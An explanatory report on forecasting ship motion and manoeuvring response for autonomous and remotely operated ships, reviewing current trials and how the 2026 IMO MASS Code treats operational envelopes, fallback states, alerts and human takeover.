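# Forecasting a ship's response for autonomous and remotely operated shipping

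## What are autonomous ships, and what is a response forecast?

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to varying degrees, operate independently of human interaction. Software or a person ashore does some of the work that a crew on board would otherwise do. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for shipping, adopted a safety code for cargo ships of this type in May 2026. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version should follow by July 2030 and enter into force in 2032. Few ships sail with no crew at all yet, but the number of trials is growing.

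A response forecast predicts a ship's future motion, position or loads from its present state, its planned commands and the sea conditions. An officer on the bridge makes rough forecasts by eye and feel, and may start a turn early because the ship is heavy and slow to respond. A computed forecast makes these predictions numerically over a stated horizon, which is how far ahead it reaches. The horizons that matter for handling a ship run from a few seconds to about half an hour.

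### Autonomy belongs to functions

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) uses "autonomous" for a process or piece of equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention, under the conditions it was designed and verified for. The rules do not simply class ships as autonomous or not, and extra automation does not by itself turn a conventional ship into a MASS. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) distinguishes autonomous from automatic equipment by verification. Automatic equipment can run without a human, but someone may still have to judge, minute by minute, whether it is safe to leave it alone. For autonomous equipment, the designers have already verified that this is safe under stated conditions.

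The MASS Code divides navigation into four functions: planning the voyage, keeping aware of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Software might follow the route while a person ashore decides when to give way and an engineer on board looks after the machinery. IMO uses "mode of operation" to describe whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated at a given time, and whether anyone is on board. The mode may change between phases of a voyage. The record attached to a ship's safety certificate has a table to record these arrangements, with a row for each function in each phase and columns for who or what performs it, who supervises, and where they are.

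Rødseth and colleagues give the example of a ship whose bridge might be empty on a clear night but fully staffed in port. They divide a short Norwegian voyage, from Orkanger to Trondheim, into ten legs and port operations, and put an operator in charge of navigation in port and in dense traffic. To decide who may be in charge at each stage, they compare two times. The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can operate safely without help. The maximum response time is the longest an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. They roughly estimate this at 20 minutes for a sleeping crew member and one minute for someone awake but busy with another task. An operator can safely be away only while the response deadline is longer than the maximum response time. The same software on the same ship can therefore count as autonomous in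 open water but not in a crowded strait, where the deadline is shorter.

### The master, the operations centre and the collision rules

One human master is responsible for the ship in every mode. Under the MASS Code, the master may be on board or ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time, and a new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

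A master ashore would work from a remote operations centre (ROC), where people can operate some or all of the ship's functions from a distance. Remote operators there may stand a watch, much as officers do on a bridge. They receive data from the ship and send commands back. They should also know the state of the communication link and when the ship has left its operational envelope, which describes what the whole ship can do and its limits. The ship must never be controlled from two places at once. One centre may run several ships, but IMO notes that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval.

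Crew, remote operators and software all have to follow COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which determine, for example, which of two ships gives way when their paths cross. A common measure of collision risk is the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the two ships will reach if both keep their course and speed. Once either ship starts to turn, the earlier CPA is no longer valid.

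### How a ship moves

A ship can move in six ways. Three are movements in a straight line. The ship surges forward when a following wave pushes it, sways sideways when a gust pushes it off the quay, and heaves upward when a long swell passes beneath it. The other three are rotations. The ship rolls when it leans from side to side, pitches when the bow climbs a wave and the stern drops, and yaws when the bow swings left or right, as it does when the helmsman turns the wheel.

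The U.S. Naval Academy's *EN400 Course Notes* (2020) explain that a restoring force acts on heave, pitch and roll, so the ship swings back and forth about a resting position, and swings most when waves arrive at its natural frequency. No similar force returns a ship to its old heading after a turn, or to its old position after it has drifted. The rudder and engine act mainly on surge, sway and yaw, which is one reason why predicting a turn and predicting a roll are largely separate problems. The two are harder to separate in heavy weather. *Navigation Safety*, a notice to shipmasters from the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), warns of broaching-to, in which a ship rides down the steep front of a wave coming from behind, suddenly changes heading and heels far over.

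### Four numbers for waves and roll

*Significant wave height* is the average height, from trough to crest, of the highest third of the waves. Some waves are much higher, though the figure is easily mistaken for a maximum. In *When Do Ocean Waves Become 'Significant'?*, Ainsworth uses the example of a US marine forecast of "seas 10 feet", or about 3 metres. The average wave in that sea is only 6.4 feet high, the highest tenth are around 12.7 feet, and a sailor should be alert for one of 20 feet. Measuring buoys derive significant wave height statistically, as four times the square root of the variance of the water surface's displacement, the formula given in *How are significant wave height, dominant period, average period, and wave steepness*, from the US National Data Buoy Center (NDBC). The figure describes how rough the surface is overall and does not predict the next wave. The MCA notice's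 estimate is that about one wave in 2,000 reaches twice the significant height. In exposed water with 10-second waves, that is roughly one every five and a half hours, but it may come at any moment.

*Wave period* is the time between one crest and the next passing a fixed point. If a moored buoy rises every nine seconds, the period is nine seconds. In deep water, the period also determines the wave's length, which in metres is roughly 1.56 times the square of the period in seconds, so a 9-second wave is about 126 metres long.

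*Encounter period* is the time between crests as the moving ship meets them, and it can be very different. ClassNK's *Guidelines on Preventive Measures against Parametric Rolling* (2023), from the Japanese ship-classification society, include the case of a ship making 20 knots with 9-second waves coming from 30 degrees off the stern. The ship meets a crest only every 25 seconds. The reason is simple enough. The crests travel at about 14 metres a second, the ship is running away from them at about 9, and each crest gains on it at only 5. A textbook from TU Delft, the Dutch technical university, has the general relation for deep water:

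ωₑ = ω − (ω²/g) · V · cos μ

Here ω is the wave frequency (2π divided by the period), ωₑ the frequency at which the ship meets the waves, g gravitational acceleration, V the ship's speed, and μ the angle between the ship's heading and the direction in which the waves travel. If the ship in the example keeps its speed but turns so that the same waves come from 30 degrees off the bow, the formula gives an encounter period of about 5.5 seconds.

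*Natural roll period* is the time a ship takes, after being tipped and released in calm water, to roll from one side to the other and back again. ClassNK estimates it in seconds as 0.8B/√GM, where B is the ship's breadth and GM is its metacentric height, both in metres. Metacentric height is a measure of how strongly the ship rights itself. A ship 50 metres wide with a GM of 2.6 metres has a natural roll period of about 25 seconds.

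That matches the encounter period in the stern-sea example, so each wave pushes in step with the ship's own swing and the roll builds up. A different mechanism, parametric roll, can set in when the encounter period is about half the natural roll period, because the waves then vary the ship's stability in time with its rolling. Changing course or speed shifts the encounter period and can move it away from either of these values.

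The natural roll period is also hard to know accurately because it depends on GM, which in turn depends on where the weight of the cargo sits. ClassNK warns that a 10 per cent error in the height of the centre of gravity may produce a 50 per cent error in GM. If the true GM is half the assumed value, the roll period in the example is 35 seconds instead of 25. Crews of large ships cannot realistically measure the period with a rolling test, and most onboard loading computers use an older formula that ClassNK tells crews of modern merchant ships not to rely on. A forecast of rolling can therefore start from the wrong natural period.

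### Three kinds of response forecast

Suppose the ship in the example is about to turn away from the swell. Its master could want to know at least three things about the ship's own behaviour, and each needs a different kind of forecast.

One kind of response forecast, a forecast of *manoeuvring response*, predicts how a ship's position, heading and speed will change over the seconds to minutes after a rudder or engine command. The output is a predicted track with times along it. A large ship has so much momentum that it stays close to its old track for a while after the rudder moves. Its stern swings outwards, and it loses speed as it turns.

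The master might also want to know how the ship will roll during the next minute, crest by crest. This is a *wave-by-wave* forecast of wave-induced motion, the rolling, pitching, heaving and other movement that waves cause. It reaches from seconds to a few minutes ahead and gives a curve, such as roll angle against time. The forecast must get the timing of the motion right as well as its size. The TU Delft textbook describes each of the six motions in a regular wave as a cosine with an amplitude and a phase angle, and the phase determines when the peak comes. If the phase is wrong by half a cycle, the forecast shows the ship leaning to port when it is leaning to starboard. *Online Seakeeping Forecast Coupling System Identification With Nonlinear Pseudo Spectral Potential-Flow* (2026), for example, reports real-time forecasts of a floating body's motion in irregular waves. The forecasts were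 tested entirely in simulation, against a detailed computation of the flow whose future values were not available to the forecasting model. The body was two-dimensional and the waves came from one direction, so the case was simpler than that of a ship in a real, confused sea.

Finally, the master may care less about any single roll than about how rough the new course will be. A forecast of *motion statistics* predicts how large the motions are likely to be over the next half hour or so and how often they will pass some limit, but not when they will occur. The wave figures above give an example. Half an hour of 10-second waves is 180 waves. If one in 2,000 reaches twice the significant height, and the waves are treated as independent, the chance of meeting at least one is roughly 9 per cent. A forecast of roll statistics has the same form, with the ship's response to the waves added. *Hybrid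 physics-data driven spectral forecasts of semisubmersible response* (2026) presents a related method for the heave of semisubmersibles, a type of floating offshore platform, in long swell. The method uses measured heave to correct the bias of a physical model and attaches probabilities to its predictions. Such a platform is a loose guide to a ship under way, which keeps changing its encounter period by changing speed and course.

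The three forecasts depend on one another for the same reason. Turning the ship out of the stern sea shortens its encounter period from 25 seconds towards 5.5 seconds, so a roll forecast that assumes the old heading will be out of date before the turn ends.

A response forecast also differs from several predictions that ships already use. A weather forecast describes wind and waves over an area, but their effect depends on the ship. A 3-metre sea can throw a small coaster about and leave a large container ship almost still. Voyage routing chooses a path across an ocean over hours and days. It may use estimates of how the ship will behave, but it does not predict the next turn or roll. Predicting what other ships will do is a different and harder problem because it depends on people. Rødseth and colleagues argue that in a complicated encounter, a control system usually cannot determine how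 the person steering the other ship will act, and that relying on its best estimate may be too risky. For its own ship, the control system at least has the planned commands to work from.

The table lists decisions that each kind of forecast could support. Evidence is needed to show how well any forecast would support them.

| Response forecast | Horizon | What it predicts | Decisions it could serve |
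|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring response | Seconds to minutes | Position, heading and speed after a rudder or engine command | When to start a turn to avoid another ship; whether a turn fits inside a channel; when to slow down before a berth |
| Wave-by-wave motion | Seconds to a few minutes | Roll, pitch, heave and other motions, with their timing | When to turn across the waves; when to launch a boat or lift a load |
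| Motion statistics | About the next half hour | Likely size of motions and chance of passing a limit | Whether to change course or speed in heavy weather; whether to change the mode of operation |

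## Why does moving the crew ashore create a need for forecasts?

Most of the ships that their owners called autonomous in 2026 still had a crew on board. The clearest examples of vessels sailing with nobody aboard did survey and surveillance work while people ashore monitored them. An empty ship depends much more on forecasts, because it has nobody who can reach the bridge within minutes and look at the sea.

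### Who is still on board

Japan has made a lot of progress in automating ordinary cargo and passenger services. All four ships in the second stage of its MEGURI2040 programme had passed government inspection as autonomous vessels by the end of March 2026, according to *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) by the Nippon Foundation, which pays for most of the programme. The container ship Genbu is new and began regular service on 30 January, according to the foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). The other three ships are conversions.

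| Ship | Type and length | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger ferry, 65 m | Shin-Okayama to the island of Shodoshima | December 2025 |
| Genbu | Container ship, 135 m | Kobe to Tokyo, with four stops | January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Roll-on, roll-off cargo ship, 174 m | Kushiro to Hitachi | March 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship, 97 m | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

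The foundation rates these ships at "Level 4", a term borrowed from self-driving cars that means full automation in a designated area and under certain conditions. A Level 4 ship can still have crew aboard. The transport ministry's notice on the ferry, MLIT's *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025), specifies that crew are always aboard, where they handle the radio and watch for other ships' lights and signal shapes. In *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), from the Japanese shipping company NYK, project director Satoru Kuwahara says the general idea is to leave the bridge unmanned when conditions permit, while people stay on the ship and step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes less stable. According to slides from the DFFAS+ Consortium, which is developing the system, the level of automation changes during a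 voyage with the sea area and the environment. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reports that the ferry's public demonstration in December 2025 took place in calm water.

In June 2026 the Korean company Polaris Shipping agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge", which could be left empty in low-risk conditions, for an ore carrier with a capacity of 325,000 tonnes. Its partners are the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the navigation firm Avikus and the classification society ABS. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) gives open-ocean passage as an example of low-risk conditions, but the partners have not yet defined "low-risk" numerically. DoHoon Kim, Polaris's chief operating officer, says the company will use its own operating data to set the boundary between human and automated operation. Jaeho Kang, co-chief executive of Avikus,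 which sells the navigation system, expects this to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code.

Norway is moving crews ashore one job at a time. The container ship Yara Birkeland and the cargo ships Marit and Therese share a technician in a remote operations centre, who works with the bridge teams still on board. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that this arrangement was approved for one ship in July 2025 and for two in October, and that a trial with three began in February 2026. By the middle of 2026 all three ships were sailing without a chief engineer aboard, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord with no crew, still carried two people while awaiting final approval. The navigator is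 supposed to go ashore next, and then the captain.

People ashore operate Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed 24-metre Norwegian vessel that surveys the seabed and carries an underwater robot. From April 2025 it worked with a support vessel nearby so that someone could watch it directly, and in October the Norwegian authorities let it work alone, according to Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025). Kongsberg Maritime, which designed this vessel and a sister vessel, reports in *Remote control* that the sister vessel has since completed a 26-day job off Australia.

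Ocean Infinity, a marine technology company, runs several uncrewed vessels at once for coastal surveillance in the Middle East and keeps small crews on its large survey ships, according to one of its executives, Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*. In August 2026 the company signed an agreement with Singapore's port authority to test autonomous and remote operations in port waters. Xinhua's *Singapore launches maritime safety initiatives* (2026) reports the agreement but gives no crew numbers or weather limits.

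The Chinese container ship Zhi Fei is harder to classify. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits it with the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage. That claim covers who steered, but not who was aboard or how rough the sea was.

### What the watchkeeper was doing

An officer on the bridge in heavy weather learns about the ship's motion partly by feeling it through the deck. The ship may take longer to return from a roll than it did an hour ago, or the bow may start slamming, which means dropping hard onto the water. Either can prompt an experienced officer to slow down or change course before anything breaks. This feel for the ship is called ship sense, and it includes looking a short way ahead. If a ship making 20 knots heads straight into the 9-second waves of the earlier example, a crest 500 metres away arrives in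 about 20 seconds, which is long enough for the officer to put off a turn.

When the officer is no longer aboard, instruments can easily replace some of what they sensed. A motion sensor measures roll better than a person can feel it, a microphone picks up slamming, and a camera or radar can observe the waves. But these instruments measure only present conditions. The officer also judged whether the next few minutes would be worse, and replacing that judgment requires a forecast.

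An operator ashore could try to make the same judgement from the same readings, and might do it well with one ship to watch, but the economics favour watching several. In the Norwegian SEAMLESS project, which demonstrated the control of several vessels as one fleet in the Oslofjord in May 2026, the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens change to the full picture. The crew is unlikely to notice a slowly growing roll that the screens do not show, so software has to decide when to call for help. It has to call before the ship reaches its limit, so that the operator has time to understand the situation and act, and this requires some estimate of how the motion will develop.

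SINTEF also says that another shore crew takes over responsibility if several ships run into trouble together. That should work for engine faults, which rarely affect three ships in the same hour, but a gale in the Oslofjord would affect all of them.

It is unclear how much awareness of the ship operators lose by working ashore. Kenneth Vestly, the technician who supervised the three Norwegian ships, told Workboat365 that it felt almost like standing on the bridge. But he also said that talking with the crews on board made it work, and the project means to bring those crews ashore. Inge Grutle, chief operating officer of Reach Subsea, says his people have shown "equivalent or better" situational awareness compared with crewed vessels, and points to the Norwegian permit as validation. The permit shows that the authorities accepted the arrangement for this vessel, but not whether someone ashore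 notices worsening motion as early as someone aboard would.

Others in the industry are more guarded. Haagensen calls uncrewed work more demanding in many ways, because people must decide from integrated data instead of direct observation. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, warns that operators with several vessels can suffer from too much data as well as too little. Kuwahara, a former seafarer, says it is hard to turn a mariner's remark that "this feels a bit different" into quantities that a manufacturer can use. He was talking about equipment design, but building a substitute for ship sense would involve the same difficulty. He also says that human lookout has clear limits at night, and that eyesight and concentration decline with age.

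These are the opinions of people whose companies build or run such ships, and none of them reports a controlled comparison. A convincing comparison would put the same officers in charge of the same ship in the same seas, once feeling the motion and once with only the screens, and record when they slowed down. Without such a result, we can only guess how much officers lose when they can't feel the ship move. Warning times are a stronger argument for forecasts because they can be calculated.

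### Would a fixed weather limit be enough?

A limit on wave height might still seem to make a response forecast unnecessary. Early unmanned operation keeps to easy conditions. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes the Korean plan as unmanned operation in "benign conditions", and the Japanese ferry sails itself only in defined ones. An operator could choose a significant wave height well below what the ship can withstand, and send someone to the bridge or keep the ship in port whenever the sea exceeds it. Such a limit is easy to write down and check, and unlike a forecast of rolling, it does not depend on knowing the ship's natural roll period. Besides, the crew of the Olympia Dream Seto are aboard to answer the radio and watch for lights, which a motion forecast cannot do.

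For some ships, a cautious rule about when to leave probably covers most of the risk. Yara Birkeland's route is 11 nautical miles long and takes about an hour, according to Yara, the fertiliser company whose cargo the ship carries, so the weather at departure is a good guide to the weather on arrival.

The argument is weaker for the ore carrier. Open ocean is low-risk because there are few ships to hit, but it also has long swells and no shelter, so a limit based only on traffic would leave the bridge empty in some of the roughest water on the route. Some uncrewed vessels also work outside mild weather. According to a company statement in AGCC's *Reach Subsea receives Letter of Approval for UK operations*, Reach Remote 1 can work within operational limits comparable to those of large support vessels, though the statement gives no wave heights. Haagensen says uncrewed operations can continue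 where sending people would be impractical or unsafe. This makes some sense, because with nobody aboard, the limits need to protect only the vessel, its equipment and other people at sea.

A cautious weather limit also stops a ship from operating in some conditions it could handle safely. The companies' announcements give no figures for time lost to weather limits, so the following example is invented. Suppose a ship is safe in 3-metre waves on a good heading but only in 2-metre waves on a bad one. A single fixed limit has to be 2 metres. If the waves on its route exceed 2 metres for 40 per cent of the year and 3 metres for 18 per cent, the limit rules out 22 per cent of the year, or 80 days, when the ship could have operated safely on some headings. Owners seem to care about such losses. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes an uncrewed vessel with a gyro stabiliser and a special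 launch system that let it handle its underwater robot in rougher seas.

The effect of those 80 days depends on who is aboard. On the ore carrier, an officer stands a normal watch on the bridge, so the owner loses some of the labour saving but no sailing time, while on Reach Remote 1 the work stops.

The Japanese plan falls somewhere between, and a fixed weather limit would be a problem for it. Kuwahara explains that a coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons or more normally has six watchkeepers, working in pairs over three shifts. The aim is to replace one of each pair with the system and sail with three. The DFFAS+ Consortium intends the ship to return to its normal watch arrangement in an emergency, but to keep two people on watch around the clock, the three would each have to work 16 hours a day. They might manage that for one night. If the weather limit applied for days at a time, the owner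 would have to carry the other three watchkeepers or leave the ship short-handed in rough weather.

### When the weather changes on the way

On longer voyages, a ship can also leave in good weather and meet bad weather later. In an early MEGURI2040 trial, a ship sailed itself roughly 750 kilometres from Tomakomai to Oarai over more than 18 hours. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) expects this to happen to automated ships. Its *自動運航船の安全についての考え方* proposes that trial voyages check whether people took over safely before the ship left its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions within which a system on the ship is designed to work.

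When waves build steadily, fixed limits can give enough warning without a prediction of the ship's own motion. Rødseth and colleagues roughly estimate that a sleeping crew member needs 20 minutes to be ready. If the significant wave height is rising by half a metre an hour, it grows by about 17 centimetres in that time. An alarm set 25 centimetres below the limit would therefore wake the officer early enough, and an ordinary weather forecast would usually have given hours of notice.

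An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to respond when the weather worsens. During a 26-day job the weather may change many times, and the operator ashore must either bring the vessel to shelter, which can take hours, or let it ride out the storm. The link to shore may also fail. Bjørg Mathisen Døving, who runs the Reach Remote programme, says that gulls nesting on the antennas occasionally interrupted the connection. The operator could manage much of this with a weather forecast and a cautious weather limit, but the vessel would spend more days in shelter.

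A wave-height limit fails most clearly when a ship changes course. If the ship in the earlier example turns so that the waves come from off the stern instead of the bow, its encounter period lengthens within minutes to match its natural roll period. The alarm does not sound because the waves are no higher, even though the ship now rolls in step with them.

Fixed limits would be more useful if a table gave a separate limit for each heading, speed and wave period. But to fill in that table, someone has to calculate how the ship responds in every case, which means forecasting its motion statistics in an office months beforehand. The calculation also assumes a particular loading, which the actual cargo may not match. The choice is then between calculating in advance, with wide margins, and calculating on board from the day's loading and the waves around the ship. Calculating on board is worthwhile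 only if it reduces those margins without making the ship less safe.

NYK plans to try the second on a car carrier due for completion in March 2026. A dedicated radar observes the waves, a computer simulates the ship's motions from its present condition, and the system proposes a course and speed that should keep those motions small. The company planned to test the system on commercial voyages, with a navigator on the bridge to accept or reject its advice.

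## What do international rules require a ship to know about its limits?

The MASS Code covers much of what NYK planned to try on its car carrier. It calls for a system that can suggest a new course or speed when the ship's motions grow too large. Under the Code, a ship should have written limits and detect when it has passed them. Several provisions also call for a warning before that happens, but none gives a figure for how early the warning should come or how often it may be wrong.

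### From a failed sensor to a contingency plan

Chapter 8 of the Code sets out terms for a ship getting into difficulty. The operational envelope (OE) applies to the whole ship. According to IMO, it includes where the ship may sail, how much traffic and what weather it can handle, and how people and software divide the work. An operational design domain (ODD) applies to a single system and may include a maximum wind speed or wave height. If one system leaves its ODD but the ship can still operate within its OE, the ship is in a *degraded state*. If the ship leaves its OE, it should enter a *fallback state* that its designers chose in advance. If it goes beyond the fallback state, a *contingency plan* applies.

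In an invented example, a cargo ship is crossing open water with nobody on the bridge. A radar measures the waves, and a program uses the readings to avoid headings where the ship would roll heavily. The ship's envelope allows significant wave heights of up to 3 metres when the radar is working and 2 metres when it is not. The record attached to the ship's certificate can include both limits, because its form provides for different limits in normal and degraded states.

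The radar fails when the waves are 1.6 metres high and rising by half a metre an hour. The program cannot work without wave readings, so it is now outside its operational design domain (ODD), and under paragraph 8.3.2.2 it should detect this itself. The ship is still inside its envelope, so it continues in a degraded state. At this rate, the ship has 48 minutes before the waves reach 2 metres.

At 2 metres the ship leaves its envelope and enters its fallback state, which might be to slow down and hold its bow into the waves. It should notify the crew and the remote operators when it does this. The fallback state should protect people, other ships and the environment until the ship can return to its envelope, and the procedure should be testable beforehand. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should also have a second, independent fallback state. This is hard to provide, because holding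 the bow into the waves takes engine power, and an independent alternative would have to work without the same engine. Near the coast the ship might anchor, but in deep ocean it can't. If the engine then fails and there is no second fallback state, the contingency plan might be to call a tug and warn ships nearby.

With the radar not working, the ship in this example has no obvious way to detect that the waves have reached 2 metres. Its designers could express the degraded limit as a roll angle instead, since the ship should be measuring its motions anyway. But a ship on a favourable heading may roll very little in 2.5-metre waves, and the alarm would then sound only after the ship had turned onto a worse heading.

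The Code is also unclear about when the ship should act. Under paragraph 8.4.1, the ship enters the fallback state when it deviates from its envelope. Under the definition in paragraph 4.12, it does so when staying inside the envelope is "not possible", which could come earlier. On that reading, the ship in the example could turn into the waves at 1.8 metres, while the turn is still fairly easy. The list of alerts somewhat supports this reading, because it includes an alert for recognising the need to enter a fallback state. But to act early, the ship needs an estimate of the coming waves.

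### Which provisions call for a forecast?

The table sorts the relevant provisions by what a ship would need in order to meet them. The item numbers refer to the Code's "expected performances", which are specific ways of meeting a broader requirement.

| Paragraph | Provision | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3.2.2 | A system detects whether it is within its ODD | Measurement |
| 18.2.4, item 1 | Remote operators know when conditions on the ship or in their centre deviate from the envelope | Measurement |
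| 19.2.4, items 1 and 2 | The ship measures its motions continuously and raises an alert when they pass set thresholds | Measurement |
| 13.4.1 | An alert sounds when a critical system has left its ODD or is about to | A forecast, or an alarm set short of the limit |
| 8.7.4 | Crew or remote operators have ample time and enough information to take over | A forecast, an alarm set short of the limit, or a fallback state that holds |
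| 16.4.3, item 1 | Changes of course or speed to avoid a collision are timely and within safe operating limits | A forecast of manoeuvring response, or limits calculated in advance |
| 19.2.2, item 5 | The ship detects "existing or predictable" stability failures | Measurement for existing failures, a forecast for predictable ones |
| 19.2.4, items 3 and 4 | The ship suggests a new speed or course to keep its motions within limits, and suggests action if the voyage plan may take it past its stability thresholds | A forecast of motion statistics, made on board or in advance |
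| 16.4.2, item 2 | The navigation system projects or predicts "future statuses" | A forecast, though of what is left open |

Paragraph 16.4.2 is the most explicit about prediction but among the least specific. A navigation system that predicted only the tracks of other ships might satisfy it. The Code's definition of situational awareness helps a little more because it covers the condition of the ship's own systems as well as its surroundings, and the projection of their future status. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) had proposed adding the ship's systems to an earlier draft. IACS's *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024) explains that a ship whose condition is unknown will receive the wrong commands. However, "condition" more naturally suggests an equipment fault, such as a failing pump, than a change in the ship's motion, such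 as a growing roll.

Paragraph 19.2.4 is the strongest argument for a response forecast. Before a system can suggest turning 30 degrees to port, it has to estimate how the ship would roll on the new heading, which no motion sensor can measure in advance. The wording does not require a live calculation, though, so a table compiled ashore would be enough.

Collision avoidance raises a similar problem, because item 3 of paragraph 16.4.3 says that an avoiding action should not create another situation with intolerable risk. If the ship in the earlier stern-sea example turned to give way to another vessel, it could end up rolling in step with the waves. A program that checks only the distance to the other vessel would not detect this risk. It also needs some prediction of the turn and of the ship's motions on the new heading.

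No provision in the table requires a wave-by-wave forecast, such as a prediction of when the ship's next large roll will come. Such forecasts may still be useful, but their developers can't cite the Code as a reason to fit them.

### Words where numbers might be

The Code sets no horizon, accuracy or probability for any of these predictions, and uses words such as "timely", "ample" and "about to". An alert would arguably fit "about to" whether it came five seconds or 20 minutes before a system left its ODD. A stability warning that proved false nine times out of ten would still count as a prediction. The Code's general provisions on approval, software and testing would also apply to a forecasting program, but they contain no such figures either.

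This is partly deliberate, because IMO wrote the Code to be goal-based. The part on navigation and stability states what a ship should achieve and leaves the means to its designers. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records a view that the Code should not create unintended barriers where technology and experience are still developing. A required forecast horizon of, say, five minutes would be hard to defend today, and would suit neither a 24-metre survey vessel nor a 325,000-tonne ore carrier.

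The numbers therefore have to come from each ship's documents, which its owner or builder agrees with the flag state (the country where the ship is registered). These documents state the weather limits and the conditions for entering each fallback state, but they need not specify how well the ship can predict that it is approaching them. Two flag states could accept very different forecasts for similar ships, and both could reasonably claim to have followed the Code.

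A flag state can also agree to waive whole chapters on navigation or stability, depending on which functions the ship automates. The certificate has a separate box for each chapter. If a ship has an autonomous navigation system but leaves stability to its crew, the provisions on measuring motions and suggesting a new course might not apply to it.

### Time for a person to take over

Paragraph 8.7.4 gives no minimum for "ample time", but the estimates from Rødseth and colleagues indicate roughly how much is needed. In the radar example, 48 minutes is plenty for a sleeping crew member who needs 20. If the ship had turned onto a bad heading and begun rolling heavily within five minutes, waiting for the roll to pass its threshold would have left too little time.

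A good fallback state can reduce the need for a forecast. If the ship can reach a safe condition quickly and stay there, the operator can take as long as necessary to understand what happened. This works well for a lost communication link in calm, open water. In heavy weather, reaching the fallback state may involve turning across the waves, and the ship might have to start that turn before it reaches its limit.

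In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the legal scholar Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction in the draft Code's rules on oversight. An autonomous function is supposed to work without human intervention, yet the Code also demands human oversight. Friedman doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist in practice. The adopted text keeps both ideas, which seem compatible if software makes the decisions and a person only has to be able to step in. Under paragraph 8.7.2, however, those responsible should "always be able and prepared" to take over, and an officer asleep in a cabin is hardly prepared in the ordinary sense. The provision makes sense for a ship whose officer may be asleep only if the ship can warn the officer early enough or keep itself safe until the officer is ready.

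The rules on alerts also cover operators who handle several ships. Abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship should count as alarms, and operators should be able to pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation. These rules allow for a gale hitting a whole fleet at once, but they do not ensure that enough people are free at the other workstations. That depends on each centre's staffing plan.

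### Is the envelope clear enough?

In 2025 research with the University of Warwick, the classification society Lloyd's Register called the envelope concept ambiguous and proposed a refined version. This version starts from the ODD and adds how the ship's systems are configured, how the ship moves from one state to another, and how people and automation share tasks.

The adopted Code addresses part of this criticism. Its one-line definition of the envelope is nearly identical to the one IACS proposed in 2024 and would not settle much by itself, but Chapter 8 includes the division of tasks between people and systems in the envelope, along with the ship's functions and states. The chapter covers changes of state unevenly. The ship's record has a table for the conditions of entry to each fallback state but no equivalent for degraded states, although a failed wave radar would put the ship in a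 degraded state first.

Some of the terms still conflict. The envelope is defined as the ship's, but the definition of an unsafe state refers to a *system* outside its envelope. The draft that IACS reviewed in 2024 had the same problem. Paragraph 9.6.2 uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps running at reduced performance, which sounds much more like a degraded state. An ODD may also include component failures, so the radar fault in the example might not take the program outside its ODD if the designers had allowed for it.

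These problems survived several rounds of editing. The chair of IMO's working group and its secretariat checked the terminology, and Spain and the United Arab Emirates' *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), a joint submission with the UK and IACS, reviewed it again for consistency shortly before adoption. For most purposes they are probably harmless, since a careful designer can redefine the terms in the ship's own documents. They matter more for an alarm that has to sound when the ship is about to leave one state for another, because its programmer needs to know exactly where the boundary is.

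### Which ships, and from when?

The Code covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. It excludes warships, other government ships in non-commercial service, and high-speed cargo craft. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) puts the minimum size at 500 gross tons, though IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships where practicable.

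SOLAS is also mainly a treaty for international voyages, so the Code clearly covers few of the ships already in service. It would cover the Korean ore carrier, but the Olympia Dream Seto carries passengers, Genbu and Yara Birkeland sail between ports in their own countries, and Reach Remote 1 is almost certainly too small. Their governments can still adopt the Code's provisions.

The Code stays voluntary until the mandatory version enters into force, which IMO (2026) expects on 1 January 2032. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian classification society, describes that date as the earliest possible. At the May meeting, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The committee kept its 2030 target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit that date.

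Before then, IMO plans an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The committee agreed to this in May, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how to run the phase and left that to the next session. That session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so there was still no agreed framework in early December.

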